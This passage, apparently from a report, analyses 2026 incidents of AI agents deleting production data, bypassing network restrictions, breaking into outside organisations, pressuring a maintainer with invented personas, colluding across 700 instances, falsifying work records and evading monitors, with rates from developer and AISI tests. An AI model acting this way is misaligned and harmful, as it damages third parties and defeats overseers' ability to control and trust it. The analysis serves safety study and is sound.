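Amazon responded that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. No customers had contacted Amazon about it. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* reports that, according to a spokesperson, an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorisation before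 acting unless users change that setting.

Amazon explains why the system allowed the deletion, while the newspaper's sources explain why it was attempted. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The sources also report a second outage involving AI tools, which Amazon says never happened. Amazon has a reason to blame the permissions because it sells Kiro, and readers can't check what the unnamed sources knew.

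The script test therefore has no clear result for AWS. Amazon says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action, which would include a script. If an engineer had asked for the environment to be rebuilt, a script might have done exactly what Kiro did. But if Kiro chose to delete the environment to solve some other problem, a script for the original task would probably have left it alone.

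Ordinary automation had caused a larger outage at AWS two months earlier, in October 2025. The 15-hour outage disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to ThreatCluster's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

### Old causes and new ones

| Cause | Replit | PocketOS | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access was broader than the task required | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Amazon |
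| Nobody had to confirm the deletion | Yes | Yes | Unclear; Amazon later required a second person's review |
| Backups were within reach | No; the rollback worked | Partly; Railway had other copies | Not reported |
| The agent chose the destructive step | Yes | Yes, according to both Crane and Railway | Yes, according to unnamed sources |
| The agent looked for a credential | Not reported | Yes, according to Crane | Not reported |
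| The agent misreported the result | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

Broad access and the agent's choice of a destructive step are the only causes that appear in all three columns, and the evidence for the second in the AWS case comes from unnamed sources. Broad access was also a cause at Knight Capital, whose router could keep trading far past the firm's own position limit. The search for a credential and the false report each appear in only one case, so we can't conclude from these accidents that either is typical of agents.

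### Which safeguards would have worked

Separate databases for development and live data would have prevented the loss at Replit. The company introduced them within days and restricted the agent to the development database by default. It also announced a planning mode, in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr points out that this still would not enforce a true freeze.

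Any one of several measures would have protected PocketOS. Railway's website already waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, so that users could change their minds, but its API did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. With the delay, Crane could have cancelled the deletion as soon as he noticed it, although the agent could still have sent the command. The delay works without anyone having to predict why an agent might delete something. A recent backup with another company would also have helped, though PocketOS would still have lost any changes made since then.

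A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab says the right scope existed, but the narrower tokens he describes are limited by where they work, such as a single project or environment, and not by which commands they allow. PocketOS used its token to manage its services' web addresses. If those services were in the live environment, a token restricted to that environment might still have been able to delete the live data. Crane therefore wants tokens that are also limited by operation, so that one for managing web addresses can't delete storage.

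Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, making the user type the volume's name, probably wouldn't stop an agent that has already decided to delete the volume, because it can type the name. The step does help people who have clicked the wrong button, because typing the name makes them look again. His other suggestions, approval by text message or email, would work better as long as the agent can't read the messages.

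Amazon's explanation suggests that a correctly configured role would have been enough to prevent the AWS incident. Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This would help against bad plans from agents as well as engineers, provided the reviewer understands what the agent is about to do.

Written instructions did not protect Replit's or PocketOS's data. Dave Shackleford, a security specialist, argues in IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) that an AI system's guardrails "are not true security controls" and that companies need limits that the infrastructure enforces. Instructions may prevent many accidents that nobody hears about, but a company can't rely on them when a single failure would destroy its data.

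### The case for blaming access

Many security specialists regard these accidents as failures of access control. IDSA, an industry group for identity security, writes of PocketOS that "the model is incidental" and argues that an inexperienced intern with too much access, or a tired developer pasting a command, could have caused the same loss. George Gerchow, another specialist whom IANS quotes, was most alarmed that the agent's credentials authorised the deletion and that the same interface controlled the backups. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, likewise recommends established security measures for agents, including isolated environments, least privilege and monitoring.

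Narayanan and Kapoor make the best general argument for this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even as AI advances, and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. They doubt that a model's judgement can be the main defence against misuse, because the model would need a great deal of information to judge a user's intentions well, and giving it that information would break the principle of least privilege.

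The same reasoning applies to accidents. PocketOS could have made sure that nothing on the developer's machine could delete production data. That would have been easier and more reliable than trying to make sure that its agent always understood the difference between staging and production. It would also have covered scripts, interns and any model the company used later.

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay in April 2025, before all three accidents. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, appeared in May 2026, a month after the PocketOS deletion. It argues against drastic measures, such as restricting which models companies can release, and for making society more resilient to AI risks. No title in *At a glance*, their list of their most important essays up to August 2026, refers to the accidents, but they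 may have discussed them elsewhere.

Replit and Railway both closed the gap within days by changing their platforms, without waiting for a better model, which supports the access-control reading. But we can learn little about simple automation from IDSA's comparison with an intern, because an intern, like an agent, can misunderstand a task, hunt for a password and choose a drastic solution. If interns are the right comparison, the best precedents for PocketOS are accidents that employees caused, and the record of faulty scripts is less relevant.

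### The case for blaming the agent's choice

On the other reading, the harm would not have happened without the agent's choice. Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything, and if it had reported the login problem and stopped, the data would have been safe, however powerful the token was. But the agent also could not have deleted the volume without a token that allowed it. Both readings can therefore be true, and blaming the permissions does not show that the model was incidental.

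Abdelwahab argues that the agent itself contributes to the harm, even though, according to his article's title, guardrails fix the problem. He writes that an agent works from its own interpretation of a task, which can drift, and that it often misjudges what a command will affect. He also claims that people stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake, while agents tend to keep going. But people don't always stop; Knight's engineers, for example, made their accident worse while trying to repair it.

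*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, rejects their view that AI is merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. Opinions about PocketOS overlap similarly, because people who blame the agent also want narrower tokens and delayed deletions.

The readings differ more in what they imply for a company that uses agents. If access explains everything, the company can list its agent's permissions, remove the unnecessary ones and choose the cheapest model. If the agent's choices matter too, the risk also depends on the model's tendency to stop and ask, and the list may be incomplete. PocketOS would not have listed the token, because nobody had given it to the agent for the task.

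The first reading is stronger on prevention, because the published accounts of the three cases don't show an agent getting past a limit that a computer system was enforcing. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, Railway accepted the PocketOS token as valid, and Amazon says the engineer's role allowed the action. The second reading is stronger on prediction, because someone who knew only how scripts had behaved with those permissions would not have expected a login problem in a test environment to end with the deletion of live data.

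### Why these accidents don't give a rate

To work out how often such accidents happen, a company considering an agent would need the number of accidents and the number of agent sessions that could have ended in one. The AI Incident Database records that an agent deleted PocketOS's data through Railway, but it does not count the sessions in which agents used Railway without doing damage.

The estimated risk depends heavily on the missing number of sessions. Suppose three accidents happened in 100,000 sessions in which an agent could delete live data. The rate would be about one in 33,000, so a company with 1,000 such sessions a year could expect an accident about every 33 years. If the three accidents happened in 100 million sessions, the same company could expect one about every 33,000 years.

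Even with full records, it would be hard to decide which sessions to count. Most coding sessions probably can't affect live data, so including all of them would make agents look too safe. Counting only sessions in which someone deliberately gave an agent access to live data would leave out the PocketOS accident, because that agent was supposed to be working in staging.

The number of accidents is uncertain too, because companies can keep agent failures private, as they can with older software. Crane mentions several more accidents with Cursor. In one, a user who asked it to find duplicate articles lost a dissertation and an operating system. Including these cases would raise the count but would not show how many sessions went well.

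To show whether agents are more dangerous than scripts, researchers would need to know how often each causes harm when doing similar work. Amazon's larger outage in October doesn't show that ordinary automation is riskier than Kiro, because AWS probably runs far more ordinary automation.

Hosting companies could collect some of the missing data. Now that Railway delays deletions for 48 hours, it could count how many users cancel in that time, which would give a rough measure of how many were unintended. It would also have to record whether a person, a script or an agent sent each request. At the time of the PocketOS accident, Railway's API handled all three the same way.

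## Do capable agents get around limits that stopped simple programs?

The systems that agents damaged at Replit, PocketOS and AWS accepted the agents' commands, so those agents did not have to get around a technical limit. Other agents have run into limits that a computer enforced. In tests and in developers' own offices, a small share of these agents looked for a way around the limits, and some broke into outside organisations' computers.

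### After a refusal

Suppose a script copies a firm's files to a backup server every night, and one night the server rejects its password. The script stops with an error, or tries the same password every ten minutes until morning. Its author may have listed a second server, but if that fails too, the script has nothing else to try. An agent with the same unfinished job can use the error message to decide what to do next. It may report the problem and wait, or it may save the files somewhere else or search the machine for a password that works.

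Saving the files somewhere else is adaptation, and the firm may welcome it if the agent has permission to use the other location. Using a password the agent has found is both adaptation and access acquisition. The agent often can't tell from the refusal alone which response is appropriate. A server returns the same message whether somebody mistyped the password in a settings file or the owner deliberately shut the agent out. An agent trained with rewards for finishing tasks may tend to treat every obstacle as a fault to repair.

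### Rates in training and in ordinary work

Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand records from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which practised tasks in environments with restricted network access. The model tried to get past the restrictions and reach the internet in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or roughly one attempt in five. It used the connection only to download data that gave it a shortcut to finishing its task. Anthropic also saw it gain wider access within its own environment when something blocked it.

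Anthropic's staff then used the model for their daily work while an automated monitor examined its completions (individual responses). The monitor found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and many of those attempts failed. The attempts were most common when the model lacked access that its task required or when an outage or a bug stopped it from working. Of these obstacles, only the missing access could have been deliberate.

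In several cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging and for stored code. Occasionally they kept trying to work around an obstacle after the surrounding software had warned them not to. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving these earlier versions.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, also tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a figure that includes rarer attempts to use a service illegitimately. Anthropic considers the rate comparable to that of Mythos 5, and found that the attempts served the user's task, not a separate goal.

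| Model and setting | What Anthropic counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, training | Attempts to pass network restrictions | About 0.05% of episodes |
| Mythos Preview, training | Successful attempts | About 0.01% of episodes |
| Mythos Preview, internal use | Attempts to get around restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Opus 5, internal use | Attempts to get around filters or network restrictions, or to use a service illegitimately | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |

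These rates are low, but they use different units. An agent may produce 50 completions in one working session. If one completion in 10,000 contained an attempt to get around a limit, and the attempts fell in separate sessions, one session in 200 would contain an attempt. In most completions, the agent never meets a limit. If it met one in only one completion per 1,000, a rate of one attempt per 10,000 completions would mean that it tried to get around a tenth of the limits it met. A company that wants to know whether its restrictions will hold needs the rate of attempts per limit met, which none of these figures provides.

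The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked for similar behaviour in models from several developers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models had to hack into a simulated system within set rules. An AI monitor flagged any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model attempted such actions some of the time, and individual models often tried several methods. More capable models did not attempt them more often, and AISI thinks training methods explain much of the variation.

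In one case, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. It failed, but AISI believes it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case that followed in July 2026. The institute was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in all.

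| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst sequence, an agent built on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm.

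Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its runs (21%), but those nine were not independent, because some agents built on what others had left. The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. Even if we treat them as one model, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, by the rule of three.

The case is weak evidence that agents can defeat enforced limits. As Scientific American reported, the agents did not break out of their sandboxes, the closed-off environments that separate them from other systems. AISI itself had given them internet access. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the open internet.

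Mistakes in the set-up explain some of the behaviour too. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. But AISI found similar actions in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. In its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI calls it uncertain how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

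### The same behaviour in a simulation

AISI later tested for such attacks in a simulation, so that no real project was at risk, and again switched off the filters. A supply chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one against targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

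AISI then changed the instructions to spell out that the agent could attack only the local systems on a list. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

Unlike the older models, Astra often asked for permission first. It got an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relies on its agents to ask before they act would need someone to give them a clear yes or no.

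The 29.2% figure describes a narrow situation in which the agent started out already stuck, because AISI first gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. The figure also counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, so GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it never tried or because it tried and failed.

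According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation. This could have made it attack more freely if it believed nobody could be hurt, or behave better if it believed it was being graded. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

In what looks like the opposite result, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take excessive access or circumvent controls in realistic tests of browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for omitting the independent findings from its launch announcement, although OpenAI's system card does describe them. Socket sells protection against supply chain attacks, so it has an interest in the subject.

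Both results can be correct, because an agent may respect controls more often on office tasks and still be more likely to attack outsiders when it is stuck on a hacking task. A firm that uses Astra to process invoices would learn more from OpenAI's tests than from AISI's, as long as its agents never get stuck in a situation like the simulated one.

### Break-ins at real organisations

In other tests, agents did get into systems they weren't authorised to enter. The largest known case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

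OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Within a few days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received impossible tasks, because the software flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. The benchmark's developers had not realised this. The agents soon worked out how to produce answers that would have passed, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

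The attack therefore grew partly out of an attempt to get around a limit that did not exist. Brown and Cox's warning about attackers who switch targets applies here. An agent that keeps trying after a barrier stops it may move on to something more valuable than what the barrier protects.

Communication between agents also changes how a firm should estimate how strong a limit is. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past a restriction. If they work separately, an average of 0.7 agents get through. If any agent that succeeds tells the rest, there is about a 50% chance (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰) that all 700 get through, for an average of about 350. Knight Capital's faulty function also spread, from one server to eight, but only because engineers changed the other seven.

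METR's account is limited because its investigators had to delegate much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long records to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR states that the report notes any removals important to its conclusions.

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity tests. An outside company's test environment was connected to the open internet by mistake.

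In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI and a second testing organisation had found further cases, and that some attempts against third parties succeeded. Since AISI describes its own agents' most serious attempts as unsuccessful, the successes probably occurred in the other organisation's tests.

### How much the hacking tasks explain

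Nearly all of these agents had been told to hack something. Hacking the wrong target is a serious mistake, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do if a company asked it to manage bookings. In AISI's tests, the developers' filters were also off, and in several of the incidents the task was impossible or the environment was connected incorrectly.

These conditions make the incidents a poor guide to how often ordinary agents will break into systems, but they don't explain why the agents went beyond what they had been asked to hack. At OpenAI, agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope and joined the attack anyway. Astra sometimes attacked outside targets even after AISI had spelled out the boundary. Clients expect security testers to attack only the networks their contract covers.

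Impossible tasks and faulty settings are also common outside laboratories. At PocketOS, some login details did not match, and the agent found a credential that nobody had given it for the job. Anthropic's internal monitoring covered much ordinary work and found a very small number of attempts to get around restrictions. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gave agents routine jobs such as research and writing at a fictional company and saw offensive hacking in some situations.

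A break-in at an Australian government website may be another exception. Help Net Security reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. If the agent was only gathering public health system statistics, as people normally do on such a portal, this would be a clear case of an agent breaking into a real organisation while doing harmless work.

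Albanese's confirmation does not establish that. Help Net Security lists the case among incidents that happened while developers or others were testing AI systems, so the agent may have been given a hacking task, as in the other incidents. A simple program that downloads everything it can find might also have collected the non-public files if they were unprotected and at links the site did not advertise, but a login would have stopped it. Until the agent's task and the site's protections are known, the case is consistent with the critics' argument but adds little support to it.

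### New in kind or only in degree?

Simple programs have broken into computers for decades. Before AI agents existed, the Morris worm already had several ways of entering a machine, and security specialists were using fuzzers, programs that feed random inputs to other software until something fails. A fuzzer can find a flaw that its author knew nothing about.

But people built those programs to break in or to find flaws. When a backup script's password is rejected, the script doesn't look for someone else's. There are almost no records of ordinary business programs gaining new access, because they could do so only if their authors had written the steps. An agent can seek new access simply because an obstacle blocks a harmless goal. That behavior is new for a firm that is replacing scripts, although hackers' tools already do it to some degree.

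Employees also get around limits, usually to get their work done. They borrow colleagues' passwords and prop open fire doors, which are violations in Reason's sense. As in the PocketOS case, employees may therefore be a better precedent than scripts, but the record of how they get around controls also has gaps. An employee who borrows a password usually knows whose it is and risks being sacked, and few companies have had 700 employees join an unauthorised project within days.

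The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". A genie in a folk tale grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The comparison likens the incidents to older failures in which programs followed instructions too literally. It fits the agents that had no clear rules about the internet, but it fits those at OpenAI less well because they had recognised the boundary before they crossed it.

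AISI describes the conduct in its July tests as "possible, sustained, and new". It was new mainly because agents deceived real people without being specifically told to. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and can't yet estimate how likely such conduct is elsewhere.

### Which limits hold

Whether a limit stops an agent depends largely on how many routes to the harm it covers. A filter that blocks listed commands stops a script that uses one of them, but an agent may find an equivalent that isn't listed. Written instructions cover more routes because they can forbid the outcome itself, but they work only if the agent follows them.

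Requiring a person's approval can stop an agent that ignores its instructions. In AISI's July incident, the maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. But a reviewer can be misled. Punto Informatico reports that in the later simulation, Astra first submitted harmless contributions and posted supporting comments under other invented names, and the reviewer then approved its code. AISI considers the margin to have been narrow in several of the real cases, because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

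A well-built sandbox works without anyone having to watch it. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, outside testers tested whether an early version could escape one. It was good at exploiting known weaknesses and misconfigurations, but it found no new flaw in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. In another case, an earlier version tried to get around an automated block that it had acknowledged was appropriate, and a second automated check stopped it.

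Stronger models may get through barriers that stopped weaker ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. Socket explains that a model can qualify as "critical" if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help.

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

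The agents were told to break in, so Zero Energy measures their ability to do so, not their tendency to do so unasked. It also made the job easier than a real company might. No security staff were watching, one Windows protection was off, and a network settings error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

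A script that could not leave its sandbox ten years ago still can't, unless somebody changes the script or the sandbox. But a defence that stopped one model failed against the next two, though nobody had weakened it, so a firm that upgrades its agent's model has to test the sandbox again.

The most dependable limits are attached to the thing they protect, so they cover every route to it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions applies whether a request comes with the right credential or a stolen one. A backup with no network connection survives whatever the agent does on the network. Haigh's advice, which he acknowledges isn't new, includes several measures of this kind, such as removing internet access from systems that don't need it and keeping tested backups.

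Such limits still have to be out of the agent's reach. If the agent can obtain an administrator's credentials, it may be able to shorten the delay or connect the backup. Similarly, if an outside clearing firm had enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit on Knight's total position, an agent could not have avoided it by switching accounts.

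## Would harm by a capable agent be noticed as quickly?

When a limit fails, an early warning can still keep the damage small. Knight Capital's managers saw unwanted positions build up from the opening of the market, and CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. In several of the 2026 agent incidents, the developer took weeks or months to learn what its agent had done. Critics of the reassuring argument expect capable agents to cause such delays by hiding their actions, though a long delay may only mean that nobody was checking.

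### When developers found out

All of these dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Agent acted | Developer or tester learned | Affected party learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | August or later | September |
| Break-ins at three companies by Google's Gemini | May | Not reported | Not reported | About four months later |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | Emailed 10 September, read the next day | September |
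| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 9 July | 16 July or later | Before OpenAI did | Second half of July |
| Break-ins at three organisations (Anthropic) | Before 23 July | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Tests by the UK's AISI | July | By 4 August | Not reported | 4 August |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Some of these delays are far longer than those in the flash crash or the CrowdStrike outage, though much shorter than the twenty years the Post Office took to accept that Horizon was faulty. Much of the difference comes from the kind of harm. People notice when eight million computers crash, and an owner soon misses a deleted database. But when an agent copies files from a statistics portal, the portal keeps working as before. A script that copied the same files might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

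The Google dates are the least certain. They come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The piece gives the time Google took to "confirm" the break-ins, but Google may have known about them earlier.

The first reports of the Medicare case left open whether an agent with a harmless task had broken into a real organisation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which summarises documents that the Australian government released in November, confirms that one had. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal. However, OpenAI was running it without the usual safeguards of its public models.

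### Slow monitoring

OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the Medicare portal 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs, so people at the company knew about it for at least 29 of those days. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff read it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email.

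Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes. Six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, which puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". The agent did not contribute to any of these later delays.

Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police system marked the tip as spam, so investigators never saw it. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts or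 make purchases, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The tip was written as if by a witness and could have deceived the police. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model hid it from Anthropic.

Anthropic had evidence of the break-ins at three organisations in its own records before anyone read them. It began to review its transcripts, the stored records of its agents' work, on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models had little reason to hide anything, because Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. The first scan missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the January break-in among them in August, while it was assembling records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

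AISI disclosed its own incident on 4 August, five days after Anthropic's announcement, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has since added real-time monitoring.

In the Medicare, Philadelphia and Anthropic cases, how long detection took depended largely on when a company started to look. Knight had a similar problem, since its warning emails went unread. Earlier and more thorough monitoring would shorten such delays for both scripts and agents.

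### Evidence of concealment

Reading records sooner helps less if the records are false. METR's investigators found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of the records of their work, apparently to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Hugging Face noticed the attack anyway. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. A victim's records provide a check on the developer's, but an agent that takes over the victim's system may be able to alter the victim's records too.

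Other developers have seen attempts at concealment. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 METR report drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of these, the agents actively tried to cover their tracks. The 44 also include sandbox escapes and invented results, so the total is not a count of concealment attempts.

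Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview reportedly found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000 completions. This behaviour reportedly appeared in earlier versions but not clearly in the final one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the model sometimes took excessive measures to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, appeared to cover them up. It also says all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, before Anthropic made some of its most effective changes to the training.

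Like the other rates per completion, this one doesn't measure how often the model was dishonest when it had something to hide. It also counts only the dishonesty that the monitor recognised. If the monitor missed nine cases out of ten, the true rate would be ten times as high, and the missed cases would include the best concealed ones.

Training against misbehaviour can make this problem worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. Anthropic tried to prevent this when it added training exercises that penalised unauthorised access and destructive shortcuts. The exercises gave no reward for finishing the task, so the model gained nothing by taking a forbidden step more discreetly. Some exercises started after a misstep and trained the model to admit it.

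Many monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, so Anthropic also tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes there. But in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, an error let the software that assigned rewards read the reasoning. This may have taught the model to leave out things that would look bad, though Anthropic doesn't know how large the effect was. The same error affected two earlier models.

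Even without such errors, Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning completely. It claims more narrowly that Mythos Preview should be worse at complicated tasks when it has to keep its steps secret, because it has difficulty carrying out a long chain of steps without writing them down. OpenAI has reportedly said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which would make this kind of check less dependable for that model.

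### How well can agents hide?

Developers test a model's ability to hide its actions separately from its tendency to do so. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret side task along with its main one without a monitor noticing. Anthropic reports that the success rate in runs with long written reasoning rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview.

An agent that chose when to act might avoid notice more often. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to act only if it was confident of staying hidden. With the most effective wording of that instruction, it attempted just one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded at it about 35% of the time. The same wording lowered its success rate in a second test, so the 35% may be a coincidence.

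Two further experiments show how much time and feedback matter:

- Anthropic gave models a password to protect while another AI system tried to extract it. No recent model could keep the password reliably over a long conversation, and Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6.
- Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheating that a training monitor had reliably caught. With one attempt at each record, the model reduced the detection rates but got none below the level that would trigger a severe alert. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the tested kinds of cheating below that level.

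Anthropic considers the 50-edit condition unrealistically favourable to the model, because it does not train its models against this monitor. The result is still a reason for companies to keep a monitor's findings from the agents it watches.

These tests could underestimate the models. In SHADE-Arena, the model gets its secret goal from its instructions, which may make the goal harder to hide than one acquired in training. A model could also do badly on purpose. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but in one separate test Mythos Preview submitted a weaker result to look less suspicious. Anthropic has "moderate confidence" that its monitoring would detect most of the harmful actions it worries about.

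### What a clean record says about the next model

Experience with earlier models provides another kind of evidence. Anthropic uses it in what it calls a continuity argument:

1. Opus 4.6 and earlier models were too poor at hiding to keep a consistent harmful goal secret through heavy use.
2. People used those models heavily and saw no sign of such a goal.
3. Those models therefore probably had no such goal.
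4. Anthropic developed Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way, so it probably has none either.

The argument doesn't require earlier models to have behaved perfectly. An agent can do harm without pursuing a hidden goal of its own, for example by recklessly deleting files to finish a job.

The strength of step 3 depends on how likely people would have been to notice that a model was dangerous. Suppose they would notice 95% of the time. A dangerous model would then have a clean record 5% of the time, while a safe model would always have one, so a clean record would be 20 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one (1 ÷ 0.05). If people would notice only 30% of the time, a clean record would be only about 1.4 times as likely from a safe model (1 ÷ 0.70).

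The last column below assumes that someone put the chance of danger at 10% before seeing the record.

| Chance that danger would show itself | Strength of a clean record | Chance of danger after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 to 1 | 0.6% |
| 65% | 2.9 to 1 | 3.7% |
| 30% | 1.4 to 1 | 7.2% |

The middle row corresponds to an agent that acts once and has a 35% chance of staying hidden, as in the SHADE-Arena result. An agent that acted often would be much more likely to be noticed. If it had an independent 35% chance of staying hidden each time, it would go unnoticed through five attempts in only about 1 in 190 cases.

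More clean records help only if they are independent. At a 30% chance of detection per record, it would take nine independent records to reach a ratio of 20 to 1. But if several models share a flaw and hide it in the same way, the ninth record may add almost nothing to the first.

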